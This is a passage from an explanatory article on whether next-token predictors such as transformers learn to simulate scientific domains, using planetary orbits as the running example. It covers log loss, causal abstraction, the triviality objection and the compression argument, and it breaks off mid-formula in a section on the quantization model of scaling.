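# Can a next-token predictor learn to simulate a scientific domain? What networks can represent and what training produces

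## Next-token predictors, simulations and three different claims

A next-token predictor is a machine-learning model that takes a sequence of items and assigns a probability to each possible next item. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, start out as next-token predictors for text. Engineers can train the same kind of network on other sequences, such as chess moves, amino acids or the recorded positions of a planet. Most of these sequences come from something that follows rules, so a network that predicted them well enough might do so by applying the rules itself. This would amount to simulating the planet or the protein internally. Whether a network could do this, whether training would favour it, and whether training actually produces it are separate questions, and answering one may not settle the others.

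### How a next-token predictor works

A token is the unit that the model reads and writes. In text, it is a word or part of a word. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. Software replaces each token with an index number, and the model receives only these numbers. Anything that can be written as a list of numbers from a fixed vocabulary can therefore serve as training data, even if it isn't language.

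The textbook's running example is the phrase "So long and thanks for". With the vocabulary cut to four words, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the phrase, and runs the model again on the result. For a long answer, the program repeats these steps a few thousand times.

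Nearly all current language models use the transformer, a network design that Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) describe step by step in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The network first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, 768 in a small model) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's place in the sequence. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer starts with an attention step, which computes a weighted average over the current position and the earlier ones, giving more weight to those whose vectors score as more relevant to the current position. A feed-forward step then processes each position separately, multiplying its vector by a matrix, setting negative entries to zero, and multiplying the result by a second matrix. Each step adds its result to its input vector, so later layers can still use what earlier ones computed.

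After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The whole computation from tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass. Every input goes through the same number of layers, so a forward pass has as many sequential steps for an easy prediction as for a hard one. A model can get more steps by writing intermediate tokens and reading them back, a practice called chain of thought.

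The numbers in the matrices are called weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large model, has 405 billion of them. Together, the weights determine what the network computes, so two transformers with the same design but different weights are, for practical purposes, different programs. The weights start out random, change during training, and then normally stay fixed while people use the model.

Training changes them to reduce a penalty called the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the phrase above continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", to which the model gave a lower probability, the loss is about 2.53. A model that gave probability 1 to every true next token would have a loss of zero. During training, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, the model always receives the true earlier tokens,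 never its own predictions, and the training program averages the losses over all positions in a batch of text. The loss therefore measures how well the model predicts one token ahead, and does not directly measure accuracy over a long stretch of the model's own output.

Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. For every weight *w*, the training program calculates the slope of the loss *L*, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little, and then moves the weight a small distance the other way:

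w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size, a small number that the engineers choose. The four scores in the example are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. If the true next word is "the", the slope for each wrong word is its probability, and the slope for "the" is its probability minus one. A step with η = 0.1 therefore raises the score of "the" by 0.067 and lowers the score of "all" by 0.044. The probability of "the" rises from 0.33 to 0.35, and the loss falls from 1.11 to 1.05. Real training carries these slopes back through the layers to the weights and takes a step for every batch, over billions or trillions of tokens.

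The training procedure contains nothing about grammar or gravity, and it does not specify how the network should arrive at its probabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues from this second point that the task that shaped a network does not describe the computation inside it, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. The essay's example is a study by Anthropic researchers of how the company's language model, Claude, predicts where a line of text will break. They found that the model represents quantities such as the character count as curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotation. This shows that a next-token predictor can contain more than tables of word frequencies. It gives much less support to the essay's further suggestion that the inside "probably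 looks like a world-model", because a training task that does not specify the method also allows the network to learn shortcuts.

### A planet as a list of numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computer Simulations in Science* defines a simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that takes the state of a system at one time, calculates its state at the next, and repeats the process step by step. The term also has broader senses, and what should count as a simulation inside a network is disputed. As a working definition, a domain simulation is any computation with three parts: a state, which holds the facts about the system that matter for its future; an update rule, which turns the present state into the next one in a way that matches the system's real dynamics; and a readout, which turns the state into a prediction.

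The simplest useful case is one planet going round one star. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, put the star at the point (0, 0) of a flat plane and record the planet's position (x, y) at regular intervals. Newton's law of gravitation gives the planet's acceleration **a** at position **r**:

**a** = −GM · **r** / |**r**|³

GM is a constant that expresses the strength of the star's pull, and |**r**| is the distance to the star. The acceleration points at the star and falls off with the square of the distance. As The Feynman Lectures on Physics point out, anyone who has the force law can follow the motion step by step with plain arithmetic. If Δt is the interval between records, a good approximation to the next position is

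next **r** = 2 · (current **r**) − (previous **r**) + **a** · Δt²

The first two terms give the position the planet would reach if it continued in a straight line at its present speed, and the last term shifts that position toward the star. The formula uses only the two latest positions because together they determine the planet's location and velocity.

To make this a task for a next-token predictor, the positions have to become tokens. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, cut each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 equal bins, and used the number of the bin as the token. Take a planet on a circular orbit at distance 1, with GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, which for the Earth would be a record about every twelve days. The first three records are then:

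| Record | Position (x, y) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.000, 0.000) | 3570, 3500 |
| 1 | (0.980, 0.199) | 3568, 3513 |
| 2 | (0.921, 0.389) | 3564, 3527 |

A model trained on such data receives only the right-hand column. Given 3570, 3500, 3568, 3513, it has to put high probability on 3564 and then on 3527. That column contains no information about a star or a force, or even about bin 3568 being next to bin 3569.

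In a simulation of this task, the state is the planet's position and velocity, which the network can recover from the earlier tokens. The update rule is the formula above. Applied to records 0 and 1, it gives (0.9209, 0.3894), which falls into the same pair of bins as the exact answer, (0.9211, 0.3894). The readout turns the new position into bin numbers and then into probabilities. Because each bin is 0.014 wide, two binned positions fix the velocity only roughly. Older positions help to narrow the estimate, and a good predictor would spread some probability over neighbouring bins.

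Other methods can also make good predictions from the same list. The crudest repeats the last displacement and ignores the star. On the numbers above, it predicts bins 3567 and 3527, which is correct for y and off by three bins for x, because the star's pull has only a three-bin effect over one interval. A much better method relies on Johannes Kepler's discovery, made before Newton was born, that planets move on ellipses with the Sun at one focus. It fits an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continues along the curve. Liu and colleagues call a network that works like this Keplerian, and one that computes forces from the latest positions Newtonian. On ordinary orbits the two may predict about equally well. If a second star passes by and pulls the planet off its ellipse, the fitted ellipse no longer describes the path, but the force calculation needs only one more term.

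Dropping the star's pull from the rule turns the method into a heuristic predictor, one that exploits regularities in the data without tracking the system by its actual dynamics. A simulator needs both the right state and the right rule for updating it. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025), a paper on learning the rules of planning problems from records of actions, likewise requires a world model fit for planning to represent states and model how they change. A network that stored the planet's position and velocity perfectly but guessed the next position from similar cases in its training data would meet only the first requirement.

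### Capacity, incentive and outcome

The capacity claim is that some setting of the network's weights carries out the simulation. The incentive claim is that weights that simulate would have a lower training loss than weights that do not. The outcome claim is that a given training run produces weights that simulate.

The first claim, that the network can represent a simulation of the orbit, does not imply the last, that the network simulates the orbit, though the two sound alike and are easy to confuse. A blank one-terabyte hard disk has room for thousands of copies of a strong chess program, and some arrangement of its bits is that program, but the disk does not play chess, and neither would a larger one. An owner who wants a chess program has a reason to prefer that arrangement of bits, but the disk stays blank until somebody writes the program onto it.

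Unlike the disk, a network in training keeps changing, because gradient descent adjusts its weights in a direction that lowers the loss. The incentive claim matters for this reason: if simulating lowers the loss, training can push the weights toward a simulation. But whether it lowers the loss depends on the data. If every orbit in the training set is a circle, the rule "turn through the same angle as last time" predicts every position exactly without using gravity, so a simulation would do no better. A simulation has an advantage only when the data include orbits that break the rule, such as ellipses, where a planet speeds up as it nears the star.

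An incentive to simulate does not guarantee that training will produce a simulator, because gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights. If training has reached a decent heuristic and every small change would make the predictions worse, the weights stay where they are, even if a distant setting that simulates would have a much lower loss.

If a network simulates a domain, then suitable weights exist. A proof that no weights of a certain design can carry out some simulation rules out every training run for that design. A failed run counts against the outcome claim only for that network, data and training recipe, and leaves the capacity claim untouched. Capacity and outcomes are therefore studied in different ways. Kolaitis and Sengupta survey theorems about expressivity, the range of functions that a design can compute under some choice of weights. These theorems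 don't cover how to find the weights. Vafa and colleagues explicitly set aside what is theoretically possible to learn and test what a trained model does. Learnability lies between the two and concerns what training can reach from realistic starting weights, with realistic data and computing time.

### Which models the claims are about

The claims concern two kinds of model: language models trained on text, and networks trained from scratch on recorded trajectories, like the list of bins above. The text includes material about planets from textbooks, almanacs and program code, mixed in with everything else people write about. For the trajectories, the experimenter knows the true dynamics and has chosen all the data.

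Training a text model involves more than pure prediction. Jurafsky and Martin describe four stages. Pretraining is next-token prediction on large collections of text. Instruction tuning keeps the log loss but applies it only to example answers to questions and requests. Preference alignment then makes responses that people or other models ranked higher more probable than the ones they rejected. The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, rewards the model when it answers correctly. Because that reward does not depend on matching recorded text, it could favour accurate internal calculation where prediction alone did little to encourage it. Current models can also call other programs. If a model writes a short orbit calculator and runs it, ordinary software does the simulation instead of the network.

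A present-day chatbot that gets an orbit right is therefore weak evidence about what next-token prediction produces by itself. The small networks trained only on trajectories give a cleaner test, because their training only minimized log loss on known data. But they are far smaller than the leading language models and their data covers only orbits, so their failures may not carry over to a larger network also trained on physics textbooks.

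## What it means for a network to contain a simulation

The state, update rule and readout of a simulation are easy to find in an ordinary orbit program because the programmer named them. A trained network has only activations, which are the unlabelled numbers its layers compute from an input. The claim that a network contains a simulation means that some of these numbers represent the planet's state and that the network's own computation updates them correctly.

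### Decoding, updating and intervention

Let *s* be the state of the system (for a planet, its position and velocity) and *F* the rule that turns it into the next state. Let *h* be the activations at some place in the network, and *D* a decoder, meaning a function from activations to states. The network simulates the system if it meets three conditions:

- Decoding: D(h) = s, so the decoder recovers the true state.
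- Updating: from h, the network computes further activations h′, in a later layer or at a later token, with D(h′) = F(D(h)).
- Intervention: if someone overwrites h with activations that decode to a different state, the network goes on to predict what follows from that state.

If the decoder gives the true state at every record, the decoded states meet the updating condition automatically, because the true states obey F. This doesn't show that the network uses the state to make its predictions. It could recalculate the state from the input at each record but predict from something else, such as memorised orbits. Overwriting the state would then leave the predictions unchanged, so the intervention condition is needed to show that the network uses what it stores.

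In the earlier example, the planet is at (0.980, 0.199) after record 1, and the force law puts its next position in bins 3564 and 3527. Suppose we overwrite the network's activations so that they decode to the same position but half the velocity. The planet should then coast half as far but fall just as far toward the star, which puts it in bins 3565 and 3520. If the network still predicts 3564 and 3527, it isn't using the stored velocity to make its prediction.

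Vafa and colleagues use a more compact formal version. They define a world model, a common term for the structure behind the data, as a set of states Φ and a map φ from inputs to states. A task fits the world model if the right answer y depends on the input x only through the state, so that y = g(φ(x)) for some function g. For two bodies in orbit, the state could be their relative positions, relative velocities and masses. Two lists of positions can lead to the same state, for example when one list starts ten records earlier than the other. A model that has learned the world model should give both lists the same answer on any task that fits the world model. It should also tend to give different answers for different states, a condition that rules out a model with one answer for everything.

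Vafa and colleagues judge a model by its behaviour on new tasks and leave out its activations, partly because the internals of large networks are hard to interpret. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use activations in their definition. They note that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a list of move sequences, and that it seems unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game. Their definition compares two ways of getting a simplified picture of the world. One simplifies the world directly, and the other passes data about the world through the network's early layers and then through a decoder. Under this definition, the network contains a world model if both give the same picture.

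Li and colleagues have the better starting point for deciding what a network contains, because the tic-tac-toe program and a real simulator can behave identically. But their definition covers only decoding, and they leave the effects of actions on the state to future work. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) calls the definition debatable and also considers only whether a model recovers the hidden variables that generated its data.

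Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, cover all three conditions with one equation. They describe both the network and the program it might implement as sets of variables, some of which determine others. The network implements the program if there is a translation τ, from activations to the program's variables, such that

τ(run of the network after a change) = run of the program after the matching change

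for every allowed change, including none at all. The name for this relation is causal abstraction. The program is an abstraction because it may leave out much of what happens in the network, and a causal one because it has to be right about what would happen after a change.

### Three ways to predict an orbit

Three different programs can make the same predictions for ordinary orbits. One looks up the latest positions in a table of stored orbits and outputs the position that came next. Another, the ellipse program, uses the Keplerian method described earlier, and the third, the force program, uses the Newtonian method.

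As the table program runs, only the number of the current entry changes. Entry numbers can be decoded into positions and velocities, but the decoder is a second table as long as the first. Moving to the next entry gives the correct next state because the orbits came from a real planet or a real simulation. Overwriting the entry number gives a correct continuation of another stored orbit, but states outside the table have no entry number. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a similar but slightly better method, which draws a smooth path through the recorded points on graphs of longitude and latitude against time. The path fills the gaps between records but does not determine where the planet goes after the last one.

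The ellipse program is harder to judge. It describes an orbit in a plane with four numbers: the ellipse's size, elongation and orientation, and the planet's place on it. Position and velocity also take four numbers, two each, and standard formulas convert either set into the other if the star's pull is known, so the decoder is short. At each update, the program keeps the first three numbers fixed and advances the planet's place, faster near the star and slower far from it. If someone overwrites the four numbers, the program continues correctly along the new ellipse. So although it never computes a force, it meets all three conditions on undisturbed orbits.

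The ellipse program fails when something disturbs the planet. Suppose a collision changes the planet's velocity at record 50. The force program gets record 51 wrong, as would any program that had no warning of the collision. When it predicts record 52, its two latest positions reflect the new velocity, so it is right again. The ellipse program fits a single curve to the 51 points from the old orbit and the new points together.

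| Condition | Table of stored orbits | Ellipse program | Force program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Only with a decoder as long as the table | Yes, by a fixed formula | Yes, directly |
| Updating | On stored orbits | On undisturbed orbits | On any orbit round the star, apart from a small step error |
| Overwritten state | Only for states in the table | Correct | Correct |
| Collision at record 50 | Recovers only if the new orbit is in the table | Wrong as long as old points stay in the fit | Wrong for one record |

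Whether a network simulates planets therefore depends on which states and disturbances the claim covers. If it covers only undisturbed orbits, we have no reason to prefer the force program to the ellipse program. Liu and colleagues found that trained transformers can resemble either, depending on how many past records they receive.

### Shortcuts, coarse models and errors that build up

Some computations meet the definition only in part. In the circular orbit example, the planet's position at record n is (cos 0.2n, sin 0.2n). A network that used this formula could give the position at record 1,000 without computing the positions in between. It would turn one correct state into another, so it would meet the updating condition for a step of 1,000 records, but not for a step of one. Nobody could insert a collision at record 500, because no activations would represent the planet at that time.

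Geiger and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a task in which a circuit sees two pairs of symbols and decides whether both pairs match or both mismatch. The obvious circuit checks each pair and compares the results. Another circuit checks the first pair, computes the final answer directly from all four symbols, and passes on only that answer. It never checks the second pair separately, but that result can still be worked out, since a matched first pair and a "yes" imply a matched second pair. If any translation between the circuits is allowed, the second circuit therefore implements the first. But to "set" its result for the first pair, an experimenter has to replace the function that computes the answer, instead of just changing a value. Geiger and colleagues accept this as implementation in a minimal sense, but doubt that it explains how the circuit solves the task. Similarly, anyone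 can calculate the intermediate positions from the orbit formula's inputs, but this does not mean that the network computed them.

Other computations skip detail instead of time. The force program treats the planet as a point and ignores its atoms, but it still simulates the orbit, because two planets with different atoms but the same position and velocity follow practically the same path. In general, a coarse description can be simulated on its own if its present value determines its next one. A room's average temperature fails this test for predicting draughts, because they depend on where the warm air is. A coarse simulator simulates the coarse system, so anyone claiming that a network contains a simulation should specify which system it simulates. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull between planets when they generated their data, because it is tiny compared with the star's. A network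 that learned those data perfectly would simulate their simplified solar system, not the real one.

A network that predicts the next state accurately may also fail to simulate many steps accurately. A one-step map computes the next state from the true current state, while a rollout applies the map repeatedly to its own output. If the system has no randomness and the map is exact, the rollout is exact too, but small errors can build up. Suppose a network that outputs plain coordinates puts the planet 0.1% too far from the star at every step. At distance 1, this is an error of 0.001, about a fourteenth of a bin. After 1,000 steps on its own output, the planet is 2.7 times as far from the star as it should be. Liu and colleagues gave a coordinate-predicting transformer the first 50 points of an orbit and had it generate the next 50. The error started small but grew rapidly, and the planet often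 fell into the sun or flew off to infinity.

In a random system, prediction error grows with the number of steps ahead even if the map is perfect. In *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, Wang, Cai and Hong (2026) trained a predictor on a sequence in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise. It learned a coefficient of 0.9001. Its mean squared error was 0.998 one step ahead and 5.10 sixteen steps ahead. The true coefficient did no better, because the extra error comes from unpredictable noise.

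Feeding average predictions back in as inputs can even give the wrong average. Suppose each value is the square of the previous one plus zero-mean noise with variance 1. Starting from 0, the best one-step prediction is 0, and feeding that back in gives 0 again. But the true average after two steps is 1, because the average of the squared noise equals its variance. Both results apply to predictors that output a single value. A next-token predictor outputs probabilities, so sampling from them can reproduce the spread if they are right.

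A rollout can also fail because part of the state is missing. Wang and colleagues moved a point in a circle and showed the predictor only one of its two coordinates. Each value occurs once on the way out and once on the way back, so the current value alone does not determine the next. A predictor that received only the current value had a sixteen-step error of 0.778. With the last eight values, the error fell to 0.056, even though training still scored only the next step. Log loss also scores only the next step, so a low loss does not guarantee a good rollout, and a claim about simulation should state how many steps it holds for.

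### The triviality objection

All three conditions require a decoder, and so far any decoder is allowed. Philosophers had already found this problem in what *Computation in Context* (2024) calls the Simple Mapping Account. On this account, a physical system performs a computation if someone can group its physical states and label the groups so that the system's changes match the steps of the computation. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object would then implement every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which.

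Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the construction. A rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, so its states during the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 are all different. If "A" stands for any of its states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and "B" for any of the rest, the rock goes through ABABABA and so implements a machine that alternates between A and B. Someone could also label its states with the successive positions of a planet, and the rock would "simulate" the orbit, but that person would have had to calculate the orbit first. John Searle similarly said that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar, as the philosopher Oron Shagrir recounts.

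Chalmers replies that implementation also depends on what the system would have done under other conditions. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock would have entered a different physical state, and nothing ensures that it would still have alternated between A and B. An automaton also has rules for states that a particular run never reaches, and Putnam's labels don't cover those. In the orbit example, nothing about the rock corresponds to a planet that starts at half the speed.

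But Chalmers concedes that this reply isn't enough by itself. Any object with a clock (a part that reliably steps through a sequence) and a dial (a part that stays wherever someone sets it) can satisfy every what-if statement about any automaton that takes no input. We label the clock's steps at dial setting 1 with one run of the automaton, its steps at setting 2 with a run from another starting state, and so on. As Geiger and colleagues summarise it, Chalmers eventually answered by splitting the automaton's state into components and requiring a separate part of the object for each. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of the objection, that over a limited time every open system goes through the sequence of states of any one run of a program. Going through one run gives little support to a claim about simulating orbits, because one run is one stored orbit.

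A neural network seems a much better case than a rock. It takes inputs, and experimenters can run it again with any input and any change to its activations, so they can check the what-if statements directly. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the objection survives even this. They studied causal abstraction with alignment maps, which are reversible functions that re-describe the activations in new coordinates. The experimenter swaps a value in the new coordinates, converts the result back into activations, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm says it should. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

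- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- suitable activations in each layer can produce any output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network gives the right answers on the task.

Roughly, this works because the activations still identify the input. A flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's variables itself from the input, then set the activations to values that produce the required output. The map contains the algorithm, and the network only has to store the input and respond to the activations it receives.

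Unlike the theorem, the experiments included networks that could not do the task. On the task with two pairs of symbols, a small network with random weights matched the algorithm on over 80% of the swaps. Sutter and colleagues also tested language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. In one example sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, and the model should continue with "Juana". With a powerful enough map, untrained models of every size matched an algorithm for this task perfectly. So the intervention condition also fails to separate simulation from stored by-products if the decoder is unrestricted.

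### Limits on the decoder and what they cost

The usual remedy is to allow only simple decoders, especially linear ones, which add up the activations with fixed weights. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their success roughly followed the model's performance on the task. A linear decoder can therefore distinguish a trained network from a random one in cases where an unrestricted decoder cannot. But it may miss a real simulation. If a network stored a planet's distance r and angle θ as plain numbers, a linear decoder would fail to recover x, because x = r cos θ is not a linear function of r and θ. Geiger and colleagues cite an actual case, in which small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols store them in a clearly non-linear form.

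It is also unclear where to draw the line between simple and complex maps. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. A more powerful map finds more, but the map itself may produce some of what it finds. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the network itself. The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* uses computational complexity to answer the older thought experiments, and the amount of computation is a sensible guide here too. The network has contributed nothing if decoding a planet's position from it takes as much work as calculating the orbit from scratch.

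Another remedy is to fix the decoder on some inputs and then test it on others. The rock fails this test because its labels stop at 12:07, and anyone who wants more has to calculate them. Sutter and colleagues' language-model map also failed on names that were not in its training data. Geiger and colleagues favour this kind of requirement because the usual reason to look for an algorithm in a network is to predict what the network will do in new cases. The new inputs have to differ in kind from the old ones, since powerful maps did work on new examples of the same kind. But a test can also be too broad, because a network that simulates single-star systems perfectly may fail on double stars. Li and colleagues allow for local world models like this, which hold for only part of the world.

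Even a simple decoder that works on new inputs may be recovering the state from the input data rather than from anything the network computed. In effect, a transformer receives each coordinate as a list of 7,000 numbers, with a one at the correct bin and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying each entry by its bin's coordinate and adding the results gives the planet's position, and subtracting two positions gives its approximate velocity. These operations are linear, so a linear decoder can get the whole state from the raw input. The same problem arises in other systems. Li and colleagues explain that, by a theorem of Floris Takens, if a system's state has n numbers, 2n + 1 successive measurements of a single quantity are generally enough to reconstruct it.

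Li and colleagues therefore call a world model learned only if no equally simple decoder can read it from the input. The force on the planet passes this test because it depends non-linearly on x and y together. But position and velocity fail it, even in a network that uses them exactly as the force program does. Evidence for a simulation then has to come from quantities that the network must calculate, such as the force or the size of the ellipse. An investigator who looks only for the force will miss a network that fits ellipses, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing beforehand what to look for.

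## The argument that predicting text rewards simulating its causes

Nobody writes a simulation into a language model by hand, so any simulation it contains must have come from training. The usual argument for expecting training to produce one is that people write because something happened or because they thought something, so a network that inferred these causes could predict their words better. Ilya Sutskever, Eliezer Yudkowsky and a pseudonymous researcher called janus made the best-known versions of this argument, though they did not all claim the same thing.

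### Sutskever, Yudkowsky and janus

Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist, uses the example of a detective novel whose last page reveals the murderer's name. He argues that a model that puts a high probability on the right name must have worked out from the clues who did it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2019 version of the argument, and he repeated it to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, in an interview transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). His general claim was that text is "a projection of the world", and that a network which compresses it well learns a representation of the process that produced it. In the same month as the Huang interview, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it.

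His early evidence came from a small network that OpenAI trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The researchers found one neuron that tracked whether the review was favourable. The reviewer's opinion is a cause of the words, so the network had recovered a cause from text alone. But the neuron is far from a simulation, because an opinion that stays the same throughout a review needs no update rule.

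Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, argued in 2023 that training on human text does not limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote it. He suggested that somewhere on the internet there is probably a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The list's author only had to multiply the primes, but a model reading from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it, which is far harder. The same is true of a page that prints a hash (a short code that is easy to compute from a text and hard to reverse) before the original text, and of the results section of a science paper, where the scientists only had to report what happened and the model has to predict it. Predicting a text can therefore be much harder than writing it, and the writers' abilities do not limit the abilities that prediction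 rewards. Yudkowsky's claim was about the prediction task, and he did not expect the models of the time to factor large numbers.

These examples depend on the order of the text, since a list with the primes first would require only multiplication. Finzi and colleagues tested the effect of order by training transformers on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final board, or as the final board followed by the moves. Computing the board from the moves takes only simple bookkeeping, but a model that is given the board first has to infer how the game got there. The board-first models had a higher loss, but the researchers estimated that they learned more structure from the data. After further training, they were also clearly better than the moves-first models at judging which side was ahead, though only about as good at chess puzzles. What a network learns from predicting text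 about a domain therefore depends partly on how people write about it.

In *Simulators* (2022), janus compares learning from text to discovering the laws of physics. With unlimited recordings from every possible starting condition, a learner could find the laws by counting how often each outcome followed each condition. The laws contain the same information as a table of these counts in a much shorter form, and janus argues that guessing them correctly amounts to minimising the predictive loss. However, janus uses "simulator" for a model that runs on its own output, adding one token at a time, with the text so far as the state of the simulation. In this sense, any language model that writes a story about a planet is simulating, whether or not its activations represent the planet's position and velocity. Yudkowsky rejected the label, arguing that working out from someone's words who they are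 and what they will say next is different from being that person, and harder.

### The argument in four premises

Put as a chain of steps, the argument runs:

1. The text depends on a process outside it, such as a planet's motion or a murderer's plan.
2. A model of that process improves next-token prediction, so it lowers the log loss.
3. Some setting of the network's weights carries out such a model.
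4. Training finds such a setting.

If all four premises hold, the trained network models the process. If that process is a system that changes over time, the result is a domain simulation. Premises 1 and 2 together make the incentive claim, premise 3 is the capacity claim, and the outcome claim also requires premise 4.

Yudkowsky's examples support only the incentive claim, but Sutskever asserts the whole chain. In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, he defended the idea that training finds the right model. He started from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs some given data. A compressor that found this program would exploit every pattern in the data, including any that only a simulation can capture, and Sutskever argued that large networks trained by gradient descent approximate such a compressor. This is the weakest step in the chain, because "approximate"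 does not specify how close they come to the ideal. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he still described the training data as the world projected by people onto text, but said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", which should not be true of a near-ideal compressor.

### What the log loss fixes and what it leaves open

The mathematical core of the argument is a formula for the expected log loss. Suppose that in some context the true probability of each possible next token *x* is p(x), and the model gives it probability q(x). Then

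Σ p(x) ln(1/q(x)) = Σ p(x) ln(1/p(x)) + Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

The left side is the expected loss. The first sum on the right is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the next token is even for someone who knows the true probabilities. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. As *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) explains, the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best possible predictor outputs the true probabilities.

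In the earlier example, "So long and thanks for", the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 and the other three words 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. If the true probabilities are 0.7 for "all" and 0.1 for each of the others, the entropy is 0.94 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms) and the divergence is 0.19, which add up to an expected loss of 1.13. Training can remove the divergence but not the entropy, which *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) calls the irreducible floor because neither more weights nor more data can lower it.

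Nobody knows the true probabilities for real text, so researchers can only estimate the floor. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses the lowest loss among many models, about 0.71 bits per byte of text, as an upper bound on the floor. On different text, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports a loss of 0.638 for the best model and estimates a floor of 0.593 by extrapolating the trend across models. If that is right, training could still remove about 7% of the best model's loss. But extrapolating from existing models estimates the limit for models of that kind, and the true entropy may be lower. For example, if no feasible network can reverse a hash, the loss on Yudkowsky's hash pages will look irreducible, even though the hash practically determines the text that follows.

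The formula depends only on the model's probabilities, so a table of stored orbits and a force calculation have the same loss if they give the same probabilities. Matching the true probabilities everywhere restricts what information a network has to keep track of, but many different computations can use that information. The formula also weights each context by how often it occurs, so a context that never occurs has no effect on the loss. janus acknowledges that, as a result, many "laws of physics" may predict the training data equally well but make different predictions about everything else.

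### What a rare simulation is worth

How strong the incentive is depends on how often a simulation helps and by how much. Suppose that one training token in a million is something like a planet's position in an almanac, and that simulating the orbit saves 2 nats on each of these tokens. This means that the model gives the right token 7.4 times the probability it otherwise would, for example 0.74 instead of 0.1. The average saving over all tokens is

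2 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.000002 nats per token

Over 10 trillion tokens, a plausible amount of training text for a large model, this adds up to 20 million nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the total is 29 million bits, or 3.6 megabytes.

It makes sense to measure the saving in megabytes because log loss is also a measure of file size. A compression program that uses the model's predictions can store a token of probability q in about log₂(1/q) bits. To store the data this way, however, the file must also include the model. Finzi and colleagues use the standard formula for the total, called a two-part code:

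total length = bits to describe the model + bits to describe the data, given the model

An extra component makes the total shorter if it saves more bits than it takes to describe. An orbit calculator with the starting positions of the planets fits in a few kilobytes and saves 3.6 megabytes, hundreds of times its own size, so an ideal compressor would include one.

The same numbers give much less reason to expect gradient descent to learn the orbit calculator. At about four bytes per token, the 7% of the loss that may still be removable is 0.12 nats per token, some 60,000 times the reduction from the orbit calculator. In a batch of four million tokens, about four would depend on the orbit, so they would have very little influence on an update averaged over the whole batch.

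The comparison so far is also with a model that knows nothing about orbits. If a heuristic such as repeating last year's pattern already saves 1.9 of the 2 nats, the simulation adds only 0.1. The total saving from simulation falls to about 180 kilobytes, which is still more than the length of the calculator, but the already tiny signal becomes twenty times weaker. Log loss, unlike the two-part code, also does not count the length of the model. A network with hundreds of billions of weights has room for long tables of positions, and if they predict as well as a short program, replacing them with one would not lower the loss.

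### Learning skills in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a theory of when such a rare skill would be learned. They propose that a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta. Each one is either learned or not, and networks learn the most useful ones first. If every quantum saves the same amount when it applies, the most useful are simply the ones that apply most often. They assume that the quantum ranked *k* helps on a fraction of the data

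p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. Adding up the savings that a network with the first *n* quanta has yet to make gives

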